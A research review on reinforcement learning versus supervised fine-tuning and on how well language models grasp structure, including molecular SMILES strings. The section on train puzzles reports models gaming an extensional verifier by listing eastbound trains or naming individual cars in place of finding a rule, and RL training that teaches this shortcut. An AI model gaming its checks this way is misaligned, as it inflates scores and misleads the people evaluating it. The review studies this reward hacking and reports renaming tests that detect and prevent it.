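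### What reinforcement learning adds

In RLVR the model continues from its own tokens, so copying along an arm earns the reward only if the first step was right. This removes the cheat that teacher forcing allows, but doesn't guarantee that the model finds the method it needs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical account of where the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from.

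Some researchers treat planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking coloured blocks, each arrangement of the blocks is a node and each legal move is an edge. The path-star problem includes the graph in the prompt, but here the prompt gives only a start and a target, so the model has to learn the graph from example paths.

The theory assumes that the model chooses its next node by looking only at the target and the node it has reached. Under this assumption, the best solution for SFT is a table of frequencies:

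P(next node k | target t, current node u) = N(t, u, k)/(N(t, u, 1) + N(t, u, 2) + …)

Here N(t, u, k) is the number of times the training paths to t go from u to k. Suppose ten training paths to node 9 pass through node 4, and nine continue to node 5 and one to node 6. SFT then teaches the model to choose node 5 with 90% probability, even if the two routes are equally good.

If no training path to node 9 passes through node 4, all the counts are zero and the model may do anything at node 4. This holds even if the data include one path from 4 to 5 and another from 5 to 9, because the SFT loss doesn't reward the model for joining them.

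For RL, Wang and colleagues first analyse the simplest form of policy gradient, the family of methods that includes GRPO. A correct path scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They prove that the loss is then identical to the SFT loss on the correct paths the model has just produced. The advantage over SFT must therefore come from the data. As the model tries different routes, it finds correct ones that were missing from the original examples, and these fill gaps in the table. GRPO also makes below-average replies less likely, an effect the theorem does not cover.

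The main experiment used a one-layer transformer and a random graph of 100 nodes. The training set included about 20% of the connected pairs of nodes. More supervised fine-tuning on the same paths steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs, while reinforcement learning raised it, at least at first.

But RL also reduced the variety of the model's answers. After the model reached 100% accuracy in training, it kept losing alternative routes until it gave only one path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs began to fall. Wang and colleagues proved that this loss of variety is to be expected without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Adding the penalty preserved variety but limited training accuracy. They conclude that the penalty helps when the starting model is already fairly capable and hinders training when the starting model is weak.

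They also studied Q-learning, a form of RL that estimates the value of each possible step and is rarely used with language models. Policy gradient had made progress without any checking of the steps, but Q-learning with only an outcome reward failed almost completely, because its estimates stopped distinguishing good steps from bad ones. With a process reward that penalised nonexistent edges, its outputs stayed varied and it did much better than policy gradient on new pairs.

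A one-layer model is much simpler than an LLM, and it is still unclear how much exploration adds in larger models. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence on both sides. In several comparisons, RLVR's advantage shrank or disappeared when the original model was allowed equally many attempts, which suggests that training mainly made solutions the model could already produce more likely. In other experiments, models trained for longer or rewarded for unlikely solutions reached answers that were hard to obtain by sampling from the original model.

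### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experimental comparison in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it under different rules. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the directions changed from compass points to "left" and "right". The prompt stated the new rules each time.

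| Task with changed rules | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, with images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures count individual steps. RL raised every score and SFT lowered every one, but SFT's losses account for more of the difference than RL's gains, which were only about three points in the card game. The RL runs also started from a model that had already had some SFT, because Chu and colleagues found that RL needed this to make the model's output format stable enough.

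*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) examined why SFT did so badly, using the same card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of Sokoban puzzles when the commands were "up", "down", "left" and "right", but none when the prompt replaced them with numbers or letters.

The researchers then prompted the model to answer in numbers but scored its replies by the old words, and it succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it was ignoring the sentence that defined the commands. That sentence had been the same in every training example, so the model could solve them without using it.

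The remedy was to use different command words in each training example. Success with unfamiliar commands rose from 0% to between 84% and 92%. But this alone did not help with harder puzzles, such as a larger grid with two boxes, so Lin and colleagues added worked solutions to the training data:

| Training of the Qwen model | Unfamiliar commands | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 0% | 19% |
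| SFT on bare answers, varied commands | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT on worked solutions, varied commands | 97–100% | 40% |
| RL after a short SFT phase | 55–76% | 10% |

SFT with both changes also matched or beat RL on nearly all the card-game tests. In the main exception, where a Llama model had to use five cards instead of four, it solved 37% of the games after RL and 23% after SFT. These results don't make RL unnecessary. SFT was partly passing on what RL had found, because the worked solutions came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on the same tasks.

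The amount of data can also make a comparison unfair. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per question did worse, but RL had generated eight replies per question. SFT nearly caught up when it was given as many correct solutions as RL had produced, about 39,000. It did about as well as RL when it was also given about 98,000 replies with wrong final answers, which made the total number of replies equal. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong replies still contained useful steps.

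The best SFT mixture did better than RL, but 90% of it came from the RL-trained model. Both this result and that of Lin and colleagues fit the theorem about policy gradient quite well. If RL helps mainly by producing new correct solutions, another model should be able to gain much of the benefit by imitating them.

The claim in the title of Chu and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) observes that Chu and colleagues' SFT data had no long worked solutions, and that other comparisons differed in things like training length. SFT is most likely to teach a shortcut when the targets are bare answers and the wording never changes. Researchers can avoid both conditions with generated problems, since a program can easily vary the wording. Worked solutions are harder to obtain, and RL is one way to produce them.

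Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) are often used together, and the evidence on combining them is also mixed. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that SFT before RL helps mainly when the starting model is weak and can do harm when the model is strong.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

RL has a weakness of its own, which is that it reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, and learns which trains are eastbound and which are westbound. It then has to state a rule that explains the difference. In the simplest case, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good reply, written in a logic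 programming language, would be:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).`

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C whose colour is red. Since the same rule can be written in many ways, the verifier doesn't compare the reply with a model answer. It runs the reply and checks that it picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. Helff and colleagues call this *extensional* verification. Unfortunately, the following reply also passes:

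`eastbound(train0).`

The answer only repeats a label from the question. The instructions call for a rule that captures the pattern in the trains' attributes, but the verifier cannot check for one.

Some models openly listed the eastbound trains. Others wrote something that looked like a rule but named individual cars, in effect "a train is eastbound if it has car0_1, or …, or car10_1". Helff and colleagues worry that the second form shows pressure to conceal the trick. That is possible, but they saw only the commercial models' final replies, which can't show why a model produced one form rather than the other.

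*Isomorphic perturbation testing* checks the same reply on a second copy of the puzzle in which every train and car has a new name. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still works, but `eastbound(train0)` refers to a train that no longer exists. A reply that passes on the original and fails on the copy counts as a shortcut. The test doesn't require a new answer from the model or access to its parameters or reasoning.

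Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles across 20 difficulty levels to models that included OpenAI's GPT-5 family. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 458 of the 498 shortcuts came in the harder ten levels. The paper's detailed table adds up to slightly different totals, 83 for the high setting and 500 overall. The next table covers the 250 puzzles in the hardest five levels. Its last column adds the first two to show what the ordinary verifier would have reported.

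| Model | Real rules | Shortcuts | Score from the ordinary verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three models, found a real rule for only 3% of the puzzles, yet the ordinary verifier would have ranked it well above GPT-5. The table also shows that when GPT-5-mini reasoned for longer, its real solutions rose from 8% to 44%, although its shortcuts increased too. GPT-5-nano produced 368 of the shortcuts, so the totals depend heavily on that one model.

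None of the models without RLVR took shortcuts. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI has not published how it trained the GPT-5 models, and Helff and colleagues only presume that it used RLVR. Two open models that certainly had RLVR, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B, took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had more of the same training, took 13. So RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts, though more RLVR may make them more likely.

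A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model for about 500 steps each, changing only the verifier. The ordinary verifier rewarded one copy, and the version with new names rewarded the other. They tracked both scores for both copies, each out of 10.

With the ordinary verifier, the ordinary score and the score under new names rose together until about step 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the other levelled off, and the final gap was about 3.5 points. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero throughout. Training with the ordinary verifier had thus taught the model the shortcut, and a small change to the verifier prevented this.

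These results all come from one benchmark, and the training experiment used only one model size. Renaming also catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A reply could identify each eastbound train by its description, for example "it has a short red car, or a long car with three wheels, or …". Such a list would still pass after any renaming but miss the general rule. Testing the reply on new trains could expose this.

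### Wrong answers that earned rewards but did not spread

A flawed verifier doesn't always make matters worse over time. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. A verifier for code runs the program on a few test cases, and wrong programs sometimes pass. MBPP has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and criteria before the data existed.

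The experiment compared models trained with GRPO on the same 250 problems, some rewarded for passing the original, weaker tests and others for passing the additional, stricter ones. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained for 400 steps, with five runs for each set of tests. All the final models were then scored on new problems with the stricter tests. Those trained with the weaker tests scored 0.20 percentage points lower, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

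The weak tests did reward wrong programs. During training, they gave 8.37 percentage points more reward than the strict tests, with no matching gain in ability. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded replies that failed the stricter tests and found that about 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of defects in the additional tests, such as using invalid inputs or requiring one particular convention.

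But the share of wrong programs among the rewarded replies stayed about the same throughout training, whereas the train shortcuts would have taken up a growing share. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, and Zhang could predict where they would occur by sampling 16 solutions to each problem before training and counting how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. This suggests that the weak tests mostly left existing errors uncorrected.

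Both studies found that a weak verifier inflates the score, but they disagree on whether training makes the inflation grow. Possible reasons include that Helff and colleagues used a larger model and that their gap opened only halfway through the run. The kind of error probably matters more. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success makes the model more likely to do it again on the next one. A wrong Python program that passes three tests usually has an error specific to that problem, so repeating it on another problem earns no reward.

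Other work that Zhang reviews supports this. Plesner and colleagues (2026) found that RLVR tolerates random marking errors of up to 15% with little damage, because such errors average out. Egashira and colleagues (2026) added systematic errors to arithmetic problems, and the results ranged from stalled progress to collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors rather than their number.

The risk that a model will be rewarded without learning the structure depends more on whether one simple trick would pass on many questions than on the share of wrong replies the verifier accepts. For example, if the task is to rewrite a SMILES string and the verifier doesn't reject copies, a model can pass by repeating the string it was given.

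## Tests that tell structure from surface patterns

Renaming the trains showed that some models had listed them instead of finding a rule. Molecules allow a similar test, because a program can rewrite a SMILES string without changing the molecule it represents. Researchers also ask models to identify which atoms their answers are based on, and some look for chemical concepts in the numbers inside a model. Each kind of test can fail to detect a shortcut that another would reveal.

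### The same molecule in different notation

The table gives toluene in four notations.

| Notation | Toluene | What differs from the first string |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical (RDKit) | `Cc1ccccc1` | – |
| Randomized | `c1ccc(C)cc1` | Order of the atoms |
| New ring numbers | `Cc%42ccccc%42` | Label that closes the ring |
| Kekulé | `CC1=CC=CC=C1` | Way of writing the aromatic ring |

The percent sign introduces a two-digit ring number. Kekulé notation represents an aromatic ring with capital letters and alternating single and double bonds. The Kekulé string may be harder than the others even for a model that works from the graph, because the model must first determine that the ring is aromatic.

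In 2025, Runcie and colleagues wrote molecules as both canonical and randomized strings in ChemIQ, their set of 816 generated chemistry questions. In one task, the model must count the bonds on the shortest path between two marked positions in a molecule. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, answered 89% of these questions correctly with canonical strings, but its accuracy fell by about 40% with randomized ones.

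In the canonical strings, the place of the second mark often revealed the distance between the two marked positions, because each string began at one of them. In `*CCOC*`, for example, the two asterisks are five bonds apart, and the second comes five atoms after the first. When the same fragment is written from another atom, as `C(C*)OC*`, the asterisks are still five bonds apart, but the second comes only three atoms after the first.

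In ChemIQ's atom-matching task, the same model succeeded in 69% of cases when the two strings for a molecule started at different atoms but otherwise followed the canonical rules, and in 52% when both strings were fully randomized. Runcie and colleagues suggest that the strings in the first condition share runs of identical characters, which a model can match without using the molecule's graph.

Average scores can hide a model's dependence on how a molecule is spelled. Asked for the systematic chemical names of 100 molecules, o3-mini named 29 correctly from canonical strings and about as many from randomized ones, but only 16 correctly from both. Some of the mismatch could be chance, since a model may answer the same question differently on a second attempt. A fair test would therefore compare the mismatch between two spellings with the mismatch between two attempts at one spelling.

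Later models answer nearly all the path questions correctly. GPT-5 made one mistake in 108, according to Blopig's *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post by one of ChemIQ's creators. ChemIQ uses both kinds of string for this task, so the large drop has probably disappeared. But GPT-5 solved only 3 of the 50 hardest problems, which ask for a molecule's structure given detailed magnetic resonance measurements.

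### A notation that gives away the label

Rewriting strings can also reveal a fault in a benchmark. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 96 records in the toxicity dataset ClinTox used Kekulé notation where RDKit would use lower-case letters. All 96 were labelled "toxic", and they made up 85.7% of the toxic compounds. A model could therefore do well by learning that Kekulé notation means toxic.

On the test compounds, this rule alone had an AUROC of 0.886. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic compound gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The same rule scored 0.778 on BBBP, a dataset of compounds labeled by whether they can pass from the blood into the brain.

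To find out whether a trained model used the clue, Kikuchi and colleagues kept the model fixed and rewrote only the Kekulé strings in the test set. The predicted probability of toxicity fell for all 17 of these ClinTox compounds, by 0.455 on average, and the model's AUROC dropped from 0.967 to 0.663. As a control, they had RDKit rewrite the same compounds in its own version of Kekulé notation. The predictions stayed close to the original ones, so rewriting alone did not cause the drops.

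Keeping the model fixed was essential because classifiers trained separately on each notation adapted to it, which hid how differently the underlying network handled the two. On four of the six datasets, these classifiers scored nearly the same with either notation. One of the four was SIDER, a dataset about side effects, yet the network that supplied the classifiers' inputs could reconstruct only 19% of SIDER's molecules from the original strings, compared with 95% from RDKit's strings.

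Training on both notations reduced the dependence but also lowered benchmark performance. With MoLFormer, a language model for SMILES strings, the average difference between the predictions for two notations of a ClinTox compound fell from 0.570 to 0.026, while the AUROC on the original strings fell from 0.999 to 0.811. Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by benchmark score would have picked the one that depended more on notation.

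Kikuchi and colleagues' experiments used specialised chemical models, so they don't show how strongly a general LLM would rely on this clue. But any model trained on the original ClinTox strings could learn it.

### Asking which atoms are meant

Small counts are easy to guess, and no molecule in ChemIQ's ring-counting questions had more than six rings. MolecularIQ, which Bartmann and colleagues published in January 2026, makes guessing much harder with questions about atom positions. The benchmark has 5,111 questions about 849 molecules and covers 30 features, such as rings, branch points and chemical groups. Some questions ask the model to write a molecule that meets given conditions.

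Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The best, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at its high reasoning setting, scored 47.5% overall, 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on locating. If most of its correct counts had been guesses, it would probably have done much worse at locating.

Many of these questions cover several features at once, and the model has to get every part right. On questions about a single feature, GPT-OSS was slightly better at locating basic features of the graph, such as rings and branch points, than at counting them (44.8% against 41.7%).

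Weaker models had a much larger gap. Meta's Llama-3.3 70B scored 11.1% on counting but 1.9% on locating, as one would expect if most of its correct counts came from guesses or shortcuts. However, locating also requires the model to number the atoms along the string, so it could recognise the right ring and still give the wrong positions.

GPT-OSS's small gap suggests that it really was finding the atoms. But its scores also depended on the notation:

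| Notation | Counting | Locating | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 49.5% | 47.2% | 2.3 |
| Randomized | 47.2% | 43.6% | 3.6 |
| Canonical order, Kekulé | 42.5% | 36.5% | 6.0 |
| Randomized order, Kekulé | 41.7% | 28.9% | 12.8 |

Bartmann and colleagues conclude that models rely strongly on familiar strings, and they report in their main text that every change of notation lowered the scores of all ten top models. In their detailed tables, however, random atom order alone lowered GPT-OSS's scores by two to four points, while SEED-OSS, another of the top models, scored slightly higher with it. Two random choices set the notation for each molecule, so the rows above compare different molecules, and differences of a few points could be due to chance. Kekulé notation lowered scores more, especially for locating.

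The two findings are compatible, because a model can find the right atoms by a method that works only in familiar notation. For example, the rule that lower-case letters are aromatic atoms identifies the correct atoms, and the correct number of them, in an ordinary canonical string, but identifies none in a Kekulé string. The six-atom digit rule failed in the same way when decalin was respelled. Bartmann and colleagues found models relying on lower-case letters when they examined the written reasoning behind wrong answers.

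The growing gap in the table fits this explanation. In the least familiar notation, a larger share of the correct counts may have come from guesses or shortcuts. The extra bond symbols in Kekulé strings may also have made the atoms harder to number.

Changing the ring numbers is a cleaner test than switching to Kekulé notation, because it adds no chemistry to the problem. Bartmann and colleagues replaced them with random numbers between 1 and 100. GPT-OSS 120B lost about four percentage points on both counting and locating, and Qwen-3 235B lost about one. But GPT-OSS 20B, at its high setting, fell from 36.1% to 19.5% on counting and from 30.5% to 14.1% on locating. Models therefore differ widely in how much they depend on the usual ring numbers.

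None of these models is recent by the standards of late 2026. In January, GPT-OSS 120B, Qwen-3 235B and DeepSeek-R1 had the top scores in both the paper and the *MolecularIQ Leaderboard*, which is run by the benchmark's creators, ml-jku. GPT-OSS 120B also scored 65.6% on ChemIQ in ml-jku's older *ChemSets Leaderboard*, compared with 57% for the best model in the original ChemIQ paper.

The MolecularIQ comparison did not include commercial models, but *MolLangBench* (Cai et al.) tested GPT-5 on related tasks. GPT-5 scored 86.2% on recognising molecular structure, 85.5% on editing molecules and only 43.0% on generating them. The leading models are now considerably newer, so all these figures probably understate what the best systems can do.

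### Chemistry training that lowered the scores

Eleven of the 38 models had received extra training in chemistry. Bartmann and colleagues compared ten of them with the general models they came from, and eight scored lower on MolecularIQ. The other two improved, one by 0.2 points and the other, ChemDFM-R, from 6.5% to 8.6%. All the scores in this comparison were below 10%, and the largest loss was 2.8 points, so the absolute changes are small.

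Part of the loss came from badly formatted answers. On average, the chemistry models' share of validly formatted replies was 18 percentage points lower than that of the models they came from. In an extreme case, ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model, never gave a valid list of atom positions when asked to locate something. But its training had included writing molecules that meet given requirements, and on the questions that ask for a new molecule it scored 17.5%, compared with 14.1% for its base model.

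Formatting does not fully explain the scores, though. TxGemma-9B gave valid answers more often than its base model (63% against 56%) but scored lower.

Most of the chemistry models were trained on different tasks from those in MolecularIQ. Their results therefore show that chemistry training doesn't necessarily improve a model's grasp of structure, but they leave open what happens when the training tasks are about structure itself, such as SMILES parsing.

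### Concepts inside the model

Tests of a model's answers do not show how the model arrives at them. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) examined the internal representations of a version of MoLFormer, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of canonical SMILES strings. At each layer, MoLFormer represents every symbol as a list of 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually.

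The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rebuilds each list from a small selection of learned features. It had 3,072 features for each layer studied, and at most 128 could be active for any one symbol. Researchers can then check which atoms activate a given feature.

Some features corresponded to pairs of bonded atoms. One responded to a carbon double-bonded to an oxygen, another to a carbon bonded to a nitrogen, and a third to a carbon single-bonded to an oxygen. An amide activated the first two, and a carboxylic acid activated the first and third. The model thus seems to represent different chemical groups by reusing features for the parts they share.

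Other features, mostly in the early layers, tracked position in the string. One became more active the later a carbon appeared. When Kenneth and colleagues respelled molecules in non-canonical form, these position features changed greatly, and the model's internal representation shifted more than when they introduced errors that made the string invalid. A respelling can move nearly every symbol, whereas a missing bracket leaves most of them where they were.

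The labels on such features are approximate. Kenneth and colleagues matched a feature to a chemical concept if its F1 score was at least 0.5. This score combines the share of the concept's atoms that activate the feature with the share of the feature's activations that belong to the concept. A feature that responded to every amide nitrogen, and also to twice as many other atoms, would just qualify. The researchers call some of their interpretations preliminary.

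A more basic problem is that a model may not use a feature that researchers can read from it. The characters `C(=O)N`, which represent an amide, are part of the model's input, so its internal values could retain a trace of the amide even if no later layer used it. Kenneth and colleagues also used a simple linear model to predict drug properties from the features, and it beat the alternatives on 16 of 21 tasks. This shows that the features contain useful information, but not that MoLFormer relies on it.

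To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Kenneth and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Cohen and colleagues and by Varadi and colleagues, in which researchers changed features in other chemical models and could steer which molecules the models generated.

### Learning left from right

In *From Syntax to Semantics*, Li, Yoshikai and colleagues (2026) combined observation with an intervention of this kind to study handedness, or *chirality*. Some molecules exist in two mirror-image forms, which can have very different effects in the body. SMILES distinguishes them by marking an atom `@` if its neighbours, in the order the string lists them, run anticlockwise, and `@@` if they run clockwise.

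A model can't simply copy these marks from one spelling to another. `N[C@@H](C)C(=O)O` and `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` are the same form of alanine, an amino acid. Two neighbours of the central carbon swap places in the second string, so the mark has to change from `@@` to `@`.

Li and colleagues trained models to turn randomized SMILES strings into canonical ones. For more than 30,000 training steps, accuracy on the handedness marks stayed at about 40% to 50%, roughly what guessing between the two marks would give. Then it rose abruptly, and at the same time overall accuracy on one set of short strings jumped from about 50% to 90%. All three versions of the model made such a jump. Accuracy on the marks for the arrangement around a double bond, which follow a more local rule, improved smoothly from the start.

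The researchers then looked for the parts of the model responsible. During the jump, three *attention heads* (components that pass information between positions in the string) in the later layers had begun to focus strongly on the handedness marks. Switching off these three heads in the fully trained model lowered its accuracy on molecules with handedness marks from 99.97% to 81.55% in one dataset. Switching off three other heads in the same layers had almost no effect. In more than 80% of the wrong translations, the string was correct apart from the handedness marks.

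This is good evidence that the model uses these heads for handedness and little else. It still got most of the molecules right without them, so other components must contribute too. Li and colleagues caution that the result does not prove the model applies the rules chemists use. Their models and MoLFormer read only SMILES, so the mechanisms in a general LLM may be different.

### Combining the tests

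A researcher could convincingly test structural understanding by taking molecules from families that were absent from training and writing each one in several ways. The same fixed model would count the relevant atoms and give their positions for every spelling, and a program would check that the positions refer to the same atoms each time. For toluene's ring, the right positions are 2 to 7 in `Cc1ccccc1`, but 1 to 4, 6 and 7 in `c1ccc(C)cc1`. The model would earn a point only if all its answers for a molecule were correct.

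The molecules should include some that are larger than those in training and some on which likely shortcuts fail, such as cyclopentylbenzene, where counting digits gives the wrong answer. Testing each spelling several times would show how much of any inconsistency is due to chance. Newer benchmarks cover parts of this. *ChemDIRT* varies the notation or the wording of the instructions, according to *MolP2SBench* (2026). *ChemCoTBench V2* checks intermediate steps.

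Properties such as toxicity have no agreed list of responsible atoms, so researchers need a different test. They can measure how well the notation alone predicts the labels, then rewrite each molecule's string and see whether a fixed model changes its predictions. To claim that the model gets its answers from a particular internal feature or component, they also need to disable it and show that the answers that should depend on it go wrong while most others stay right.

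## Training on molecular strings

Many chemistry models learn by filling in hidden characters of SMILES strings. Jang and colleagues object that a hidden character often has several right answers. If the last character of `CCO` is hidden, oxygen gives ethanol, nitrogen gives ethylamine and carbon gives propane. All three are real molecules, but only the character in the original string counts as correct. If the three were equally common, the best possible prediction would give each a probability of one third, for an average loss of 1.10. A complete string has only one correct count of six-membered rings, so a model trained to predict that count can reach a loss of zero.

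The objection is fair, but the older method can still teach a model which atoms tend to fit where. MoLFormer, which was trained this way, developed features for pairs of bonded atoms. Even when a task has a single right answer, a model may reach it by counting ring digits.

### Five parsing tasks

In May 2025, Jang and colleagues published CLEANMOL, a two-stage training scheme. In the first stage, a model learns to answer the five kinds of question about SMILES strings described earlier, with 50,000 examples of each. In the second, the same model is fine-tuned on a practical task, such as predicting the product of a reaction. Both stages use SFT, and the parsing targets in the first stage contain only the final answer.

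The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 10,000 new molecules. The last two columns differ only in how the researchers chose the training molecules.

| Task | GPT-4o, shown five examples | Qwen2.5-7B, trained on this task only | Qwen2.5-7B, all five tasks, medium difficulty | Qwen2.5-7B, all five tasks, random molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a chemical group | 87.5 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
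| Count rings | 59.6 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 92.1 |
| Measure the longest carbon chain | 28.6 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 98.9 |
| Write the canonical string | 10.8 | 75.9 | 92.6 | 78.5 |
| Join two fragments | 19.3 | 33.7 | 88.4 | 73.5 |

GPT-4o is an old model and was given only five examples, so its column mainly shows that the tasks were not trivial for a general model in 2025. The comparison between the two middle columns is more informative. Training on all five tasks raised Qwen's accuracy at joining fragments from 33.7% to 88.4%. Qwen must have learned something useful from the other tasks, though it could be the conventions for writing a canonical string as much as an understanding of the graph. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model trained, joined fragments correctly 88.6% of the time after training on that task alone, and gained little from the others.

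Training only on molecules of medium difficulty raised the average over the five tasks from 88.4% to 93.3%, but lowered ring counting from 92.1% to 87.5%. Ring counting probably fell because this selection removed molecules with very few or very many rings from training, while the test still included them. Training only on the easiest molecules lowered ring counting to 70.0%.

A model that had learned a general way to find rings should not need training on every ring count, so the drop suggests that Qwen's method was partly tied to the range of counts it was trained on. Writing the same molecules as different strings, or asking which atoms form the rings, would give clearer evidence, but Jang and colleagues scored only the final answers.

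### From parsing to reactions

The second stage tested whether parsing helps with reactions. The model had to predict the starting materials for a given product (the precursors), the reagents that make a reaction work, or the product. Jang and colleagues compared three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One went straight to the reaction task. Another first trained on 250,000 examples from Mol-Instructions, a collection of ordinary chemistry questions and instructions, and the third first trained on the same number of parsing examples. These are the percentages of answers that exactly matched the recorded ones:

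| Training before the reaction task | Precursors | Reagents | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 12.4 | 79.4 |
| Ordinary chemistry instructions | 54.1 | 14.2 | 88.8 |
| Parsing tasks | 58.1 | 14.7 | 89.0 |

Training on parsing raised the score for precursors by 12.5 points, but training on ordinary chemistry data accounts for 8.5 of those points. Compared with this fairer control, parsing added 4.0 points for precursors, 0.5 for reagents and 0.2 for products. All the results come from single runs, so the last two differences are too small to mean much. The control's answers for products were slightly closer to the correct molecules by some measures of similarity.

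The control differs in more than its questions. The results table lists it as using SELFIES, another way of writing molecules as text, and Jang and colleagues trained it with the settings from the original Mol-Instructions paper. The 4-point gain could partly reflect these differences.

Software can easily generate parsing examples from any list of molecules, and these examples prepared the model for predicting reactions at least as well as the same number of ordinary chemistry examples. It is less clear whether the model used the molecules' structure to predict reactions, because better knowledge of common strings might be enough to explain the results.

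Gains on reaction tasks can come from surface patterns alone. In *Augmenting Molecular Language Models with Local n-gram Memory*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a memory for short runs of neighbouring characters to small models trained only on SMILES. The memory has no access to the molecular graph and can't connect the two distant ends of a ring. Yet it raised one model's accuracy at predicting precursors from 42.9% to 44.6%, slightly higher than that of a version with about three times as many parameters.

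Jang and colleagues also tested the models on predicting molecular properties. On BACE, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks an enzyme linked to Alzheimer's disease, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 63.9% for Llama and from 53.3% to 63.8% for Qwen. Training on structure seems to have helped with biology, but they reported no control with other chemistry data for this test. An earlier specialised model had reached 82.1%.

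In another test, the models predicted energies from quantum chemistry. Parsing practice cut Qwen's average error from 15.9 to 0.005, while Llama's was 0.005 with or without it. Qwen's initial error was thousands of times larger than Llama's, probably because Qwen sometimes wrote absurd numbers. Parsing practice seems to have corrected this, which is useful but is little evidence that Qwen learned chemistry.

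### Writing out the whole graph

*Back to Basics* (Wang, Feng and Wei, 2026) introduced MolBasic, a training scheme whose central task is listing a molecule's atoms and bonds, which CLEANMOL does not require. The model learns to turn a canonical SMILES string into a list of which atoms are bonded to which, and to turn such a list back into SMILES. Six other tasks cover atoms, bonds, the molecular formula and chemical groups.

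The base model was Qwen3-8B, and the training molecules came from PubChem, a large public database. For each task, the model first trained on answers alone. It then trained on worked solutions for three tasks where it was still weak. GPT-5 wrote these solutions, and the researchers reviewed them.

| Task | Qwen3-8B before training | MolBasic |
|---|---|---|
| SMILES to graph | 0% | 94.65% |
| Graph to SMILES | 0% | 85.66% |
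| Recognise a chemical group | 72.67% | 98.14% |
| Count bonds of one type | 45.81% | 82.90% |
| Count atoms of one element | 51.86% | 73.01% |
| Count all bonds | 3.07% | 49.00% |
| Write the molecular formula | 0% | 44.04% |
| Count heavy atoms | 6.09% | 42.44% |

Heavy atoms are all atoms except hydrogen. The top and bottom rows seem inconsistent at first, because a correct list of bonded atoms contains every heavy atom. If MolBasic wrote out the graph and then counted its entries correctly, it should get the number of heavy atoms right about 95% of the time.

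However, the two tasks require different steps. To write the graph, the model can work through the string one atom at a time, looking back to find where each branch or ring began, without keeping a total. To count atoms, it has to keep a running sum or group the atoms and add up the groups. The printed worked solution for counting groups them, adding the atoms in the ring, the side chains and the oxygens without writing out the graph. The training therefore taught MolBasic to produce a graph when asked for one, but not to use it to answer other questions.

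The questions also differ slightly, because Wang and colleagues removed molecules with very long graph descriptions from the conversion tasks only. The counting tasks may therefore include somewhat larger molecules, on which errors were more frequent, but this could hardly explain a gap of 52 points.

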